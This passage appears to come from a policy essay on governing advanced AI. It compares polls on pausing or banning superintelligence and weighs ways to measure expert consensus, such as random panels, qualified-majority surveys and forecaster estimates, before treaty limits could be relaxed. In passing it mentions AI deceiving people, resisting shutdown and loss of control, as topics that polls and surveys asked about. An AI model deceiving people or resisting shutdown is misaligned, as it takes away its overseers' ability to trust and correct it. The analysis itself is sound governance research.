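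Hardin also quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as claiming that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, but the other 95% include people who were undecided and some who would leave it to normal business. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 16% supported either leaving it to normal business or developing it as quickly as possible.

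In this poll, people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But some quiz questions were about whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down, so people who already distrusted AI may have scored better.

The choices on offer can change the result completely, as recent American polls show.

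| What people chose between or responded to | Result |
|---|---|
| Barring systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| Such a ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
| "Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control" (paraphrased) | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
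| Pausing advanced AI to reduce the risks, or continuing | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |
| A careful approach to AI, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |

The first three results come from the same 1,007 likely voters, whom the AI Policy Institute surveyed in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute concludes that voters were rejecting an absence of rules more than asking for a ban. This seems right, so a government could cite the same survey to support either keeping a prohibition or replacing it with standards. The fourth result comes from a September poll by Public First for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026), and the fifth from a Fox News poll (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

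In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast (Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026)). Polls like this one show that people are uneasy, but not what would relieve their unease. These opinions may also be weakly held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A single advertising campaign could create or eliminate public support that depends on such opinions.

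Support for limits also does not necessarily mean support for an international agreement. Fox News (2026) found American voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting alone. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against, but its question used a more favourable wording that left out China.

Public First also polled Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, and 45% to 51% of people in each of the six countries supported a pause (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026)). Those countries have about 8% of the world's population, and Finke notes that data is sparse almost everywhere else. China would hold one of the two votes on ending the halt under the MIRI draft, but there appears to be no published Chinese poll on waiting for proof of safety. Even if there were one, outsiders might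 doubt that people had answered freely.

### Ways to measure a scientific consensus

The simplest method is the appointed council that Finke suggests, and expert approval belongs to the only kind of condition that Finke grades high for accuracy. But with a small council, the result depends on who is chosen, even if nobody cheats. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 62% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If the limits could end once three-quarters of a panel gave an answer below 10%, the field as a whole would fail the test, but a randomly chosen panel of twelve would pass about 27% of the time. If the parties drew a new panel every year, the chance that at least one would pass within five years is about 79%, even if nobody's opinion changed. A panel of 100 would pass less than 1% of the time. The result also depends on the question. With the wording about losing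 control, a panel of twelve would pass only about 6% of the time.

The International AI Safety Report is another model. Bengio chairs it, and 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for its first edition, published in January 2025. Its writers summarise the evidence and set out where experts disagree, without voting or recommending policies. A report like this could show the parties which findings experts no longer dispute, but it could not trigger a relaxation unless the parties added a specific question and a rule for answering it. Because Bengio signed the statement, governments that want to lift the limits might also distrust a negative answer. Governments that want to keep the limits might likewise distrust a positive answer from a chair who had called the danger overblown.

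A survey that requires a qualified majority needs no chair. The parties could require approval from, say, two-thirds of the researchers who answer, plus separate majorities of American, Chinese, company and independent experts. The Montreal Protocol uses a similar rule for groups of countries. Company researchers do not always favour speed, as the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" showed, but the separate majorities would keep them from outvoting everyone else. Each added majority, however, gives another group the power to block relaxation.

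The parties could instead ask people with a good record of prediction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a preprint, summarises a 2022 study in which superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave it 3%. If the parties would accept a risk of at most 1%, their decision would depend on which group they asked. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, and estimates can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The preprint mentions an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of such risks differed by a factor of nearly a million for this reason. Forecasts about the next model are more useful, because testers can soon compare them with the results and give more weight to whoever was right.

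### Capture, and a consensus that never comes

Any of these methods would give companies and campaigners a reason to influence who counts as an expert. Volunteers would be the worst choice. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The parties could reduce the problem by fixing the list of eligible experts before they sign, for example everyone who published at certain conferences in the previous five years, and drawing names at random. Nobody could then join the list in order to vote, but after a decade it would leave out many of the people who best understood the newest systems. Employers could still pressure their own experts, so the ballots would have to be secret.

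Consensus may also never form. Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost zero to 99%, and some of the disagreement is about values or what counts as evidence, which better tests would not settle. Supporters of the statement can reasonably answer that a technology should wait if its own experts cannot agree whether it would kill everyone. This argument is strong for superintelligence, where a mistake might be irreversible, but much weaker for a small increase in a compute cap, because the parties could study the result and stop there.

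Experts would be more likely to agree if asked a narrower question. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe might still accept that a model trained with twice the compute, at a monitored site, would be safe enough to study. The parties could therefore ask experts about one step at a time and keep the statement's much broader question for the last step.

Public approval is harder to divide into steps this way, because few voters will follow a dispute about doubling a cap. The parties could leave the smaller steps to experts and governments and hold national votes only before allowing superintelligence. If scientists were satisfied but voters were not, the limits would stay, as the whaling ban stayed after scientists had finished their work.
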